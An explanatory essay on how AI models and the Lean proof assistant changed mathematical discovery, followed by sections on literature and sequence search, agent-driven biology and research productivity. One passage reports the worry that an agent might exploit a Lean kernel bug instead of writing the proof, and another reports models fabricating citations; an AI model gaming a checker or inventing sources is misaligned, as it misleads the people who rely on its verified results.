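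The formal statement has to match the theorem people have in mind. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody who knows Lean would spot this. Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy because Mathlib already contained one that experts had vetted.

The code also has to compile, which can take a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine, it ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He runs such code in isolation because Lean is a general programming language, and a malicious file could delete data. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled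 without errors on the University of Waterloo's computers.

Buzzard's third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Somewhere in millions of lines, an author could redefine a key term so that a familiar-looking statement becomes trivial. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers guarded against this by putting the trusted statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the trusted statement.

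The last danger is a bug in the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that such bugs were rare for years, then spiked briefly in 2026 after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, but Breitner had seen no agent try this unless asked. He built a checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. That checker and several others accepted the Riemann proof.

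On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without AI and which another mathematician had been reading for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours people wrote to Vakil about problems that AI models had found. Volunteers certified 17 million lines in a day, far less time than the months experts had spent on Masullo's argument without settling it.

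Aaronson observes that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. This record alone is weak evidence. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But only about 45% of the 722 papers had any, so three papers drawn at random would all lack it about 17% of the time. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason for confidence.

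### What a certified proof leaves open

Many theorems lack a trusted statement in Mathlib. A draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, since wrong definitions would probably have made it false.

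Lean code can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 October theorems with Lean code had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows a subtler mismatch, in which OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still has a valid formal proof, but a mathematician who learns the method from the paper cannot assume that Lean has checked that method.

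Alpöge's release avoided this mismatch because it had no paper, so mathematicians had to extract the ideas from code. Alpöge traces the strategy to Sergei Stepanov's proof of a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method counts zeros of a function with multiplicity, which requires something like differentiation, and nobody can differentiate whole numbers in the usual sense. Alpöge and Claude built a substitute from a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the argument ends by using the chain to limit how large certain sums over primes can become, and a counterexample to the hypothesis would push them past that limit.

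That outline is still far from a proof that a person can follow. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, that reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proved none of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted the shortened Lean proof, which has about 76,000 lines in one edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. A week later *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves out the central arithmetic bound. Aaronson expects a full explanation to take years, while Alpöge expects much shorter arguments soon. The rapid shortening of the Lean version gives Alpöge's view some support, though short code can still be hard to understand.

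In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the three November results by how "digested" they are. The Euler proof, which has a paper that people can read, ranks first, and the Riemann proof ranks last. How digested a proof is affects future research, because mathematicians often value a hard problem for the methods they develop while solving it. Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

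Some mathematicians also doubt that certification amounts to knowledge. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes theorems checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority because he has not convinced himself of them. But mathematicians have long relied on theorems whose proofs they never read. Lean replaces trust in referees with trust in a program that anyone with a large enough computer can run.

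### Lean, the models or both

Lean had existed for thirteen years and Mathlib for nine when the results began to arrive in large numbers. Neither changed abruptly in 2026, but the models improved quickly, which suggests that the models caused the jump. The order of events supports this. In February OpenAI tried a model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, without a proof assistant. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that, based on expert feedback, at least five of the answers appear correct. The Erdős and Grothendieck counterexamples were both found before anyone formalized them. The Next Web describes the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof as a further step after the 88-hour search, and more than half of the October papers had no Lean code.

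First Proof also shows what was missing. OpenAI at first believed its answer to the second problem was probably right and later concluded that it was wrong. With ten answers, experts can sort this out. With thousands, the cost of checking becomes a large part of the cost of a result:

cost per correct result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance that an attempt is right

Suppose an attempt at a proof costs $100, and an expert charges $5,000 to check it, while an AI system can formalize it and run the checker for $100.

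| Check | 1% of attempts right | 10% of attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | $510,000 | $51,000 |
| Formal proof | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show how the two improvements multiply. A better model cuts the cost tenfold, cheap checking cuts it about 25-fold, and together they cut it 255-fold. The $100 check also depends on the models, because AI removed the bottleneck of writing formal proofs. Checking a finished proof in Lean was always cheap by comparison.

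Checking matters even more inside a long proof. If each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof had a 1-in-10,000 chance of an unnoticed error, the chance that all were sound would be about 5%. Because the kernel checks each proof, an agent can build on another agent's theorem without trusting its author. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

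The agents needed more than the kernel to coordinate their work. In Anthropic's first attempt at Fermat, they lost track of the project and stopped collaborating. They succeeded after the team added Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of statements and shows which ones still need proofs. The Next Web credits the success to the platform rather than a better model.

A checker can also help train a model. The model writes many proofs, the kernel accepts some, and training makes the accepted kind more likely. No person has to grade the attempts, and a persuasive but wrong proof isn't rewarded. Google DeepMind used this method for a system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in 2025 with a general-purpose model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Outsiders can't tell how much feedback from Lean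 went into the internal models of 2026. If it was a lot, Lean contributed more to the discoveries than the order of events suggests.

The Fermat proof builds on Mathlib and adapts 106 files from Buzzard's project and a related one. At the agents' pace, however, writing as many lines as Mathlib contains would have taken about two days. Mathlib was probably more valuable as a source of trusted definitions and as a large body of examples from which models could learn to write Lean. People spent years on both. Volunteers could not have certified the Riemann hypothesis in a day without a statement that experts had already vetted.

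The discoveries also drew on ordinary mathematical literature. Alpöge and Buckmaster's September results on fluids extended a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which small ripples added to a flow grow until they dominate it. Tao (2026) called it one of the major promising approaches to the problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge spent weeks guiding Claude towards combining two ideas, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

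On this evidence, stronger models produced most of the jump in discovery. The jump in what mathematicians can accept as proved required both the models and Lean. Lean had advanced slowly for over a decade without the models, and the models alone would have left experts with a growing number of plausible arguments to check.

### Fields where no program can certify an answer

Software is the field closest to mathematics. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted a widely used compression library to Lean. The AI then proved the code correct for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only some. As in mathematics, the proof guarantees only what was stated, so if a programmer leaves a requirement out of the specification, the code can be proved correct and still behave wrongly.

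In the physical sciences, a proof can establish what follows from a model but not whether the model fits the world. Lean can certify that the Navier–Stokes equations break down, but this helps very little in forecasting the wind. Before the problem was solved, Tao wrote that an answer either way would not radically change how people model the weather, because they already know from experience where the equations work.

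Researchers in such fields remain in the top row of the table, except that they check attempts with an experiment instead of an expert. AI can make attempts cheaper, but if an attempt costs $100 and each test costs $5,000, making attempts free saves only $100 of every $5,100. A higher success rate helps far more. AlphaFold2 made attempts both cheaper and more likely to succeed, with the help of a large archive of solved structures and a regular contest. A field with few reliable past results has neither the training data nor a quick way to test a new model.

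Parts of mathematics have the same difficulty. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, says journal papers must be judged on both correctness and interest, and Lean can check only correctness. For example, Lean can verify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting. Mathlib's maintainers also have to judge whether definitions are general and code is reusable. In September they had around 3,000 proposed changes open, did not accept AI reviews, and could not add the Fermat proof in its existing form.

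AI models can still help where no certificate exists, by looking for mistakes. The readers of Masullo's draft used them this way. A specific objection is often much easier to check than a whole argument. In July, while preparing for a workshop, Buzzard missed a false claim in an AI-written exposition. Another AI system found an explicit counterexample, which he could check directly. A model's failure to find a mistake is much weaker evidence, because the argument may contain a kind of mistake that the model cannot recognise.

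## Literature and database search

A proof assistant can confirm an answer once somebody has it. Sometimes the answer is already in print, or can be found by combining two papers that nobody has read together. A collection of *n* records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair might reveal something that neither record shows alone.

| Records | Possible pairs | Working time at one pair a minute |
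|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | two weeks |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | about 420 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 4 million years |

Doubling the collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If the number of readers also doubles, they will cover only about half the share of pairs they covered before.

### Weitzman's limit

The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this arithmetic in *Recombinant growth* (1998). He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses plants to breed better ones. In his theory, new ideas come from combining old ones, and each success adds material for further combinations.

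Suppose a field starts with 100 ideas, tries every new pair once per round, and gets a useful idea from 1% of them. After five rounds it has about 2,000 ideas, and growth is still accelerating. If its researchers can examine only 5,000 pairs per round, with the same success rate, they have about 350 ideas after five rounds and gain 50 more each round after that. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited much more by how many potential ideas people can turn into usable form than by how many they can generate. That work includes testing and developing ideas, so a better search tool eases only part of the limit.

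Most combinations may also be worthless. Jones reports that the economist George Akerlof is said to have answered one such calculation with, "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" In a later model that builds on Weitzman's, Jones treats ideas as recipes of random quality. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of 1,000 recipes will on average be about 7.5 times as good as the mean recipe, and the best of a million about 14.4 times as good, so searching a thousand times as many recipes only about doubles the quality of the best one.

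### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that a useful connection between published findings could go unnoticed in the medical literature. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow so much that the skin turns white and then blue. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients often had thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and vessels that constricted too readily. Papers on fish oil reported that it thinned the blood, made platelets less likely to clump and relaxed the vessels. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson connected them and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

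Swanson later turned this into a procedure. A researcher starts with a disease, lists the terms that recur in papers about it, and searches for substances that affect what those terms describe. The researcher then discards any substance already mentioned in papers on the disease and reads about the rest. Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to do the searching.

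A clinical trial soon followed, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the typical patient on fish oil could stand the cold for about 46 minutes before an attack, up from 31. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the doctors could no longer trigger an attack in five of 11 on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. If fish oil did nothing, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about 12% of the time. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* still calls the evidence preliminary. The doctors said they ran the trial because of how the fatty acids in fish oil affect blood vessels, so they may have reached the idea without Swanson.

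In 1988 Swanson linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven separate connections, and later trials also gave the link some support. But over the following decades the method produced few other treatments that anyone confirmed in patients. Many developers tested new programs by checking whether they could rediscover the fish oil and magnesium links, which does not show that a program can find anything new.

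A larger difficulty is the number of bad suggestions. Suppose 20,000 medical terms form about 200 million pairs, of which 2,000 are worth a clinical trial. A program that keeps 90% of the good pairs and only 1% of the others returns about two million suggestions, of which about one in 1,100 is good. Real programs may do worse, because linking terms such as "inflammation" connect almost everything in medicine. Someone then has to filter the suggestions by reading the papers behind each one, as Swanson did himself, and a trial costs far more than the reading. Most medical researchers already have more hypotheses than they can afford to test.

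### Matching a cancer gene

Molecular biologists had much more success with databases of sequences. In 1983 Russell Doolittle of the University of California, San Diego, used his computer to compare part of a human protein, platelet-derived growth factor, with a collection of protein sequences. The protein makes cells divide when a wound heals. It closely matched v-sis, a gene through which a monkey virus causes cancer. Doolittle and his collaborators concluded that the virus had picked up a growth-factor gene from its host. The match suggested that the virus causes cancer by supplying cells with a constant signal to divide. A team in London published the same match within weeks. Both sequences came from ordinary laboratory work by people studying different problems.

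A thorough comparison of this kind takes time proportional to the length of the new sequence multiplied by the size of the database. GenBank, the American public database of DNA, grew from about 680,000 letters at the end of 1982 to 51 million at the end of 1990, so the same search would have taken 75 times as long on the same computer. In 1985 David Lipman and William Pearson published a faster program that could search a protein database in minutes on a personal computer. BLAST, published in 1990, looks for short stretches that match well, extends only those, and stops when the match gets worse. Its developers reported that BLAST was about ten times as fast as existing programs of similar sensitivity. Within about seven years of Doolittle's match, any biologist with a new gene could routinely look for its relatives.

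Speed was only part of the reason. A biologist with one new gene needs *n* comparisons with a database of *n* records, far fewer than the n(n − 1)/2 needed to compare everything with everything. BLAST also estimates how many matches at least as good would turn up by chance:

E = K·m·n·e^(−λS)

Here *m* is the length of the new sequence, *n* the total length of the database and *S* the score of the match, while *K* and λ depend on the scoring system. If a match has an E of 10⁻¹² and the database becomes a thousand times larger, E rises to 10⁻⁹, and chance is still an extremely unlikely explanation. Swanson had no such figure for a connection between two sets of papers, so an expert had to judge every suggestion.

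A low E-value in a BLAST search shows that two sequences are related, but related genes can have different functions, so biologists still have to test what a new gene does. BLAST can also miss distantly related proteins, which can keep a similar shape after their sequences have diverged too far to match. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes sequence comparison as the usual way to find new CRISPR systems, and reports that Jennifer Doudna and colleagues have developed a machine-learning method to find more enzymes.

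### Online journals and narrower reading

Easier access to the literature can also change what researchers read. The sociologist James Evans analysed 34 million articles for his 2008 paper *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*. He found that as more of a journal's back issues went online, authors tended to cite newer articles and to concentrate their citations on fewer articles and journals. Evans suggested that people leafing through printed volumes had come across older and less closely related work, while search engines and links took them quickly to papers that others already cited. If so, online search would make researchers less likely to find unexpected pairs like Swanson's.

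Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault found the opposite in the literature as a whole, reporting in 2009 that citations had become more dispersed over the long run. A team at Google Scholar found in 2014 that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, a share that had grown by 28% since 1990. Google has an interest in that result because it runs a search engine for papers, but the result is consistent with the 2009 finding.

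These replies show that citation did not narrow overall, but not what would have happened without online access. Evans tried to estimate that by comparing journals that went online at different times, but such comparisons are easily skewed. In 2015 the economists Mark McCabe and Christopher Snyder showed that the huge increases in citations that earlier studies had credited to online access disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the articles. Narrower citation is therefore a plausible side effect of search, but the evidence for it is disputed.

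### Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had marked problems as open on the site to mean only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers, one of them from 1961. Weil deleted the post.

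The models of 2026 went on to solve open problems themselves, but finding the old solutions was useful too. A keyword search easily misses an old paper that states a problem in different terms or answers it in passing. A language model can search by meaning, and a mathematician can then check its suggestion by reading the paper. That check takes much less work than the clinical trial that Swanson's suggestion needed.

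In 2024 the research organisation FutureHouse tested PaperQA2, its AI system for searching the literature, on biology questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2 answered 66% of all the questions correctly, while human experts answered 68%. It could decline to answer, and 85% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 74% for the experts. In a second test, PaperQA2 compared claims in biology papers with the rest of the literature. It reported an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of them. Nobody could check a whole field this way by hand, because each claim has to be compared with thousands of papers.

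Language models cite more accurately when they have access to the papers. Asai and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o, answering without retrieving papers, made up 78% to 90% of its citations. Their system, OpenScholar, retrieved passages from 45 million papers before answering, and its citations were about as accurate as those of experts. Current models are much stronger than those tested.

Both tests score the answers a system gives. A researcher checking whether a result is new needs to know instead how often a search finds nothing when an answer exists. Measuring that would require a complete list of what is in the literature. Bloom's list is a small example of the problem, since he knew the subject well and still missed several solutions.

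### The search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a search that went beyond finding known answers. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that sequence databases now double every four years. The usual programs collect relatives of a known gene and sort them by features somebody chose in advance, so they miss oddities nobody thought to list. Experts may notice these when they look at the sequences, but they can't look at billions of them.

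Anthropic's agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that typically copy RNA into DNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents gathered more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. The work took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). At one minute per enzyme, a person would need over 3,300 hours.

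One of the 20 reports concerned a known type of reverse transcriptase from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. An agent noticed a partner gene and a long row of repeats, of about 200 letters each, next to the enzyme's gene. It found them by reading the DNA itself, and Yoon and colleagues traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR, where the spaces between repeats hold short sequences that guide an enzyme to matching DNA. In laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists, the row of repeats produced distinct short RNAs during an infection. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

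Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them. According to Recul, Mestre later called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied.

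The agents worked more independently at some stages than at others. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The technical report is more detailed. According to Bot Mutiny, it says that the search ran without human intervention but that the authors directed the later analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, quoted by Recul, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

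If Mestre's account is right, people had already found this pattern without the agents, so the agents made the search much faster but didn't make a new kind of search possible. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes told The New York Times that many in the field knew about these systems, which is consistent with Mestre's account. But neither Mestre nor Shipman suggests that anybody had inspected 200,000 reverse transcriptases for oddities of every kind, as the agents did in a day. Biologists can't tell from one disputed find how much such a survey would uncover. They would need to know how many of the other 19 candidates are both new and real.

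### From a match to a discovery

A biologist quoted in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports this. Japanese researchers reported its strange repeats in 1987. In 2005 three groups searched databases and found that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested a form of immunity. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. The database search supplied the decisive clue, but even a perfect search in 2005 would have left seven years of laboratory work. An agent could not have found the clue in 1987, because the databases then held too few viral and bacterial sequences.

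Sequence search is the strongest candidate for a qualitative change in what science can do. By 1990 GenBank held 51 million letters of sequence, too many to compare with a new gene by hand, and BLAST made that comparison routine. But the change took several years and many small improvements, and it applied only to the narrow question of whether a sequence has known relatives.

The evidence mostly suggests that searching the written literature has helped science gradually, and nobody has shown that it lastingly raised the rate of discovery. AI search may have crossed a threshold for finding old results stated in unfamiliar terms. The Erdős solutions are good examples, though a mathematician who knew the right paper could have found any one of them. The contradiction test is a better candidate for a sudden jump, because it involves comparisons that no group of readers would have time to make.

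How much more agents will add depends on how much time and money it takes to check their findings. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each biomedical test as slow, expensive and only partly informative. If a biologist needs six months to work out what one candidate system does, the 20 reports from a single day's search would take one biologist ten years to check.

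## Why more research output can leave discovery unchanged

A biologist who has 20 candidate systems but can check only two a year has to decide which to study first. Choosing a question is one of several steps between a better research tool and a finding that changes a field. Researchers also have to judge whether the tool's output is right, and reviewers and readers have to find time for it. A laboratory may need to rearrange its work before the tool saves much time. Any of these steps can prevent most of the gain, so a field may publish far more papers with little increase in discoveries.

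### Research productivity and Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

They calculated research productivity by dividing the technology's growth rate, taken from its record, by the number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

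Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8% a year, which compounds to an 18-fold drop in about 41 years. The team also found declines in agriculture and medicine.

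Falling productivity per researcher doesn't necessarily mean slower progress. Bloom and colleagues say chips kept improving because companies hired enough researchers to offset the decline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the baseline for measuring productivity, since each doubling starts from a much higher level. After 20 doublings, a chip holds about a million times as many transistors, so the next doubling adds about a million times as many as the first did. If that doubling takes 18 times as many researchers as the first, each researcher still adds about 58,000 times as many transistors as one did at the start.

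Whether to measure proportional or absolute changes depends on the use. In weather forecasting, each halving of the starting error adds the same number of days to the forecast, so it makes sense to count doublings and halvings. For a customer who pays by the transistor, the absolute number matters more.

The Moore's law figures also give an idea of what a better tool can do. Suppose a tool doubles what every chip researcher achieves, companies keep adding researchers as before, and chips become harder to improve as they get denser. In the first year, chips gain almost one extra year of progress. The speedup fades because researchers reach harder problems sooner. After ten years chips are about six years ahead of the old path, and they never get much more than ten years ahead. Although the doubling is sudden, the gain arrives too slowly to count as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts'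 definition. A tool that kept improving, as AI models have, would keep renewing the speedup.

### More papers from researchers who use AI

Most fields have no measure of progress like the transistor count, so studies of AI in science usually count papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three servers, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To learn what AI-assisted writing looks like, the team had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They treated authors as adopters from their first abstract that looked AI-assisted, then compared them with similar non-adopters.

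After adoption, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The increase was largest, at 43% to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that much of the benefit came from easier writing in English.

The extra papers were harder to judge by their prose, so editors could no longer treat polished writing as a rough sign of careful work. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal in 2024.

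Kusumegi and colleagues say they cannot establish cause. Their method may exaggerate the increase, because an author who writes more papers has more chances to be flagged as an AI adopter, and the adoption date always coincides with a paper. It also misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text. The data end before stronger reasoning models arrived, so the effects may be quite different now.

Hao, Xu and colleagues covered a longer period and more kinds of AI in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained a model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The model flagged about 311,000 papers (0.75%), many of which used older machine learning methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did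 not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, the team used a program to turn each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre to the farthest point in samples of papers. By this measure, the range of topics was 4.63% narrower for AI papers than for other papers. There was also 22% less engagement between papers that cited the same AI paper, which suggests that researchers were gathering around popular topics without building much on each other's work. The amount of available data explained AI users' choice of topics better than funding or a topic's original popularity, which explained little.

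The career figures are hard to interpret because productive scientists may adopt AI sooner. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they cannot fully establish cause. Their estimates have also changed considerably. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, cite a 2024 version of the study in which AI users published 67% more papers and became team leaders four years earlier.

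The narrowing is small and may partly reflect vocabulary. Papers that mention neural networks share many words, so they could appear close together even when their subjects differ. The 4.63% is also a difference between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI. AI users write less than 1% of all papers, so they could narrow science as a whole only by drawing people away from other topics, though their share is growing fast.

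Researchers' reading habits changed in the opposite direction. When Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023, Kusumegi and colleagues compared the visitors that Bing and Google sent to arXiv. Bing's visitors began opening books 26% more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Researchers who adopted language models also cited more books and slightly newer work. Both studies could be right, since a scientist can read widely and still choose a problem with plenty of data.

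### What happened when motion sensing became cheap

A games controller provided a better test of cause, because nobody had designed it for research. Microsoft released the Kinect in November 2010 for $150. It recorded movement in three dimensions, which researchers had done with cameras costing $10,000 to $20,000, along with a lot of custom software. A week later, a Spanish student published code that let other computers read the sensor. Even a novice could then collect usable motion data, according to *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020).

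Furman and Teodoridis followed computer scientists and electrical engineers for four years before and after the release, and matched each group with researchers who had similar records.

| Group | Papers a year, before | Papers a year, after | New co-authors a year, before | New co-authors a year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-sensing researchers | 1.18 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Their matched group | 1.21 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
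| Outsiders who took up motion sensing | 1.07 | 1.68 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Their matched group | 1.09 | 1.02 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

In the full analysis, motion-sensing researchers increased their output of papers by 9% relative to the matched groups, and outsiders increased theirs by 65%. Researchers of both kinds also worked on a wider range of topics than before. One researcher who had studied sound waves began to develop ways of detecting seizures in infants from audio and video.

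*Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) found that once the Kinect sensor was cheap, teams had less need of motion-sensing specialists. Specialists from other fields joined instead, by collaborating with generalists, who have broad knowledge. *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* (Teodoridis, 2021) gives the example of archaeologists who used Kinect to let people explore three-dimensional models of historical sites.

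The 65% figure calls for more caution than the 9% figure. Furman and Teodoridis defined outsiders as people who began to publish on motion sensing after the release, so the group may include many who were about to become more productive anyway. The outsiders' output on other subjects also rose, by 36%. Furman and Teodoridis see this as a wider benefit of the sensor, but we would also expect it if the outsiders were simply entering a productive period.

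The experts' equipment became roughly a hundred times cheaper and they no longer needed to do much of the programming, but their output rose by only 9%. They still had to choose problems, run studies and write papers. The larger change was probably in who could study movement and for what purposes, which paper counts don't capture well.

### Submissions and reviewers

By 2026, AI had made papers much easier to produce, and conferences were struggling with the volume. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. *Explaining the New Policies*, by STOC's committee, predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The committee limited authors to five submissions each, but STOC's public list still reached 1,665. The committee is concerned that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without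 understanding the problems or the solutions. Authors must therefore give their names, post their papers publicly and submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work.

Other conferences have the same problem. By the STOC committee's figures, submissions for 2027 rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. It now limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major machine learning conference. In 2024, ICLR submissions received nearly four reviews each. At that rate, 60,000 papers would need about 230,000 reviews.

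Writing and research by AI will probably keep getting cheaper. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 million now would then cost less than $1,000 in five years. Reviewing will not become a thousand times cheaper unless AI also does much of it.

### Whether AI could slow science

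Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that making papers easier to produce could slow progress. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress, by the measures they cite, stayed constant or slowed. They compare AI companies' efforts to speed up research to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

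The main proposed mechanism is limited attention. When a field produces more papers than its members can read, people fall back on well-known work, and new ideas are less likely to be noticed. For example, if researchers in a hypothetical field can properly assess only 500 papers a year and pick them at random, each paper's chance of being assessed falls as output grows beyond 500.

| Situation | Papers written | Good papers | Good papers found |
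|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| With AI writing | 2,000 | 120 | 30 |
| With AI writing and screening | 2,000 | 120 | 102 |

In the second row, the field produces more good papers than before, but readers find fewer of them because only 6% of all papers are good. In the third row, a program discards three-quarters of the weak papers and keeps every good one, and readers find twice as many good papers as they did before AI. Real readers don't choose at random, but the signs they use, such as careful prose, have become less reliable.

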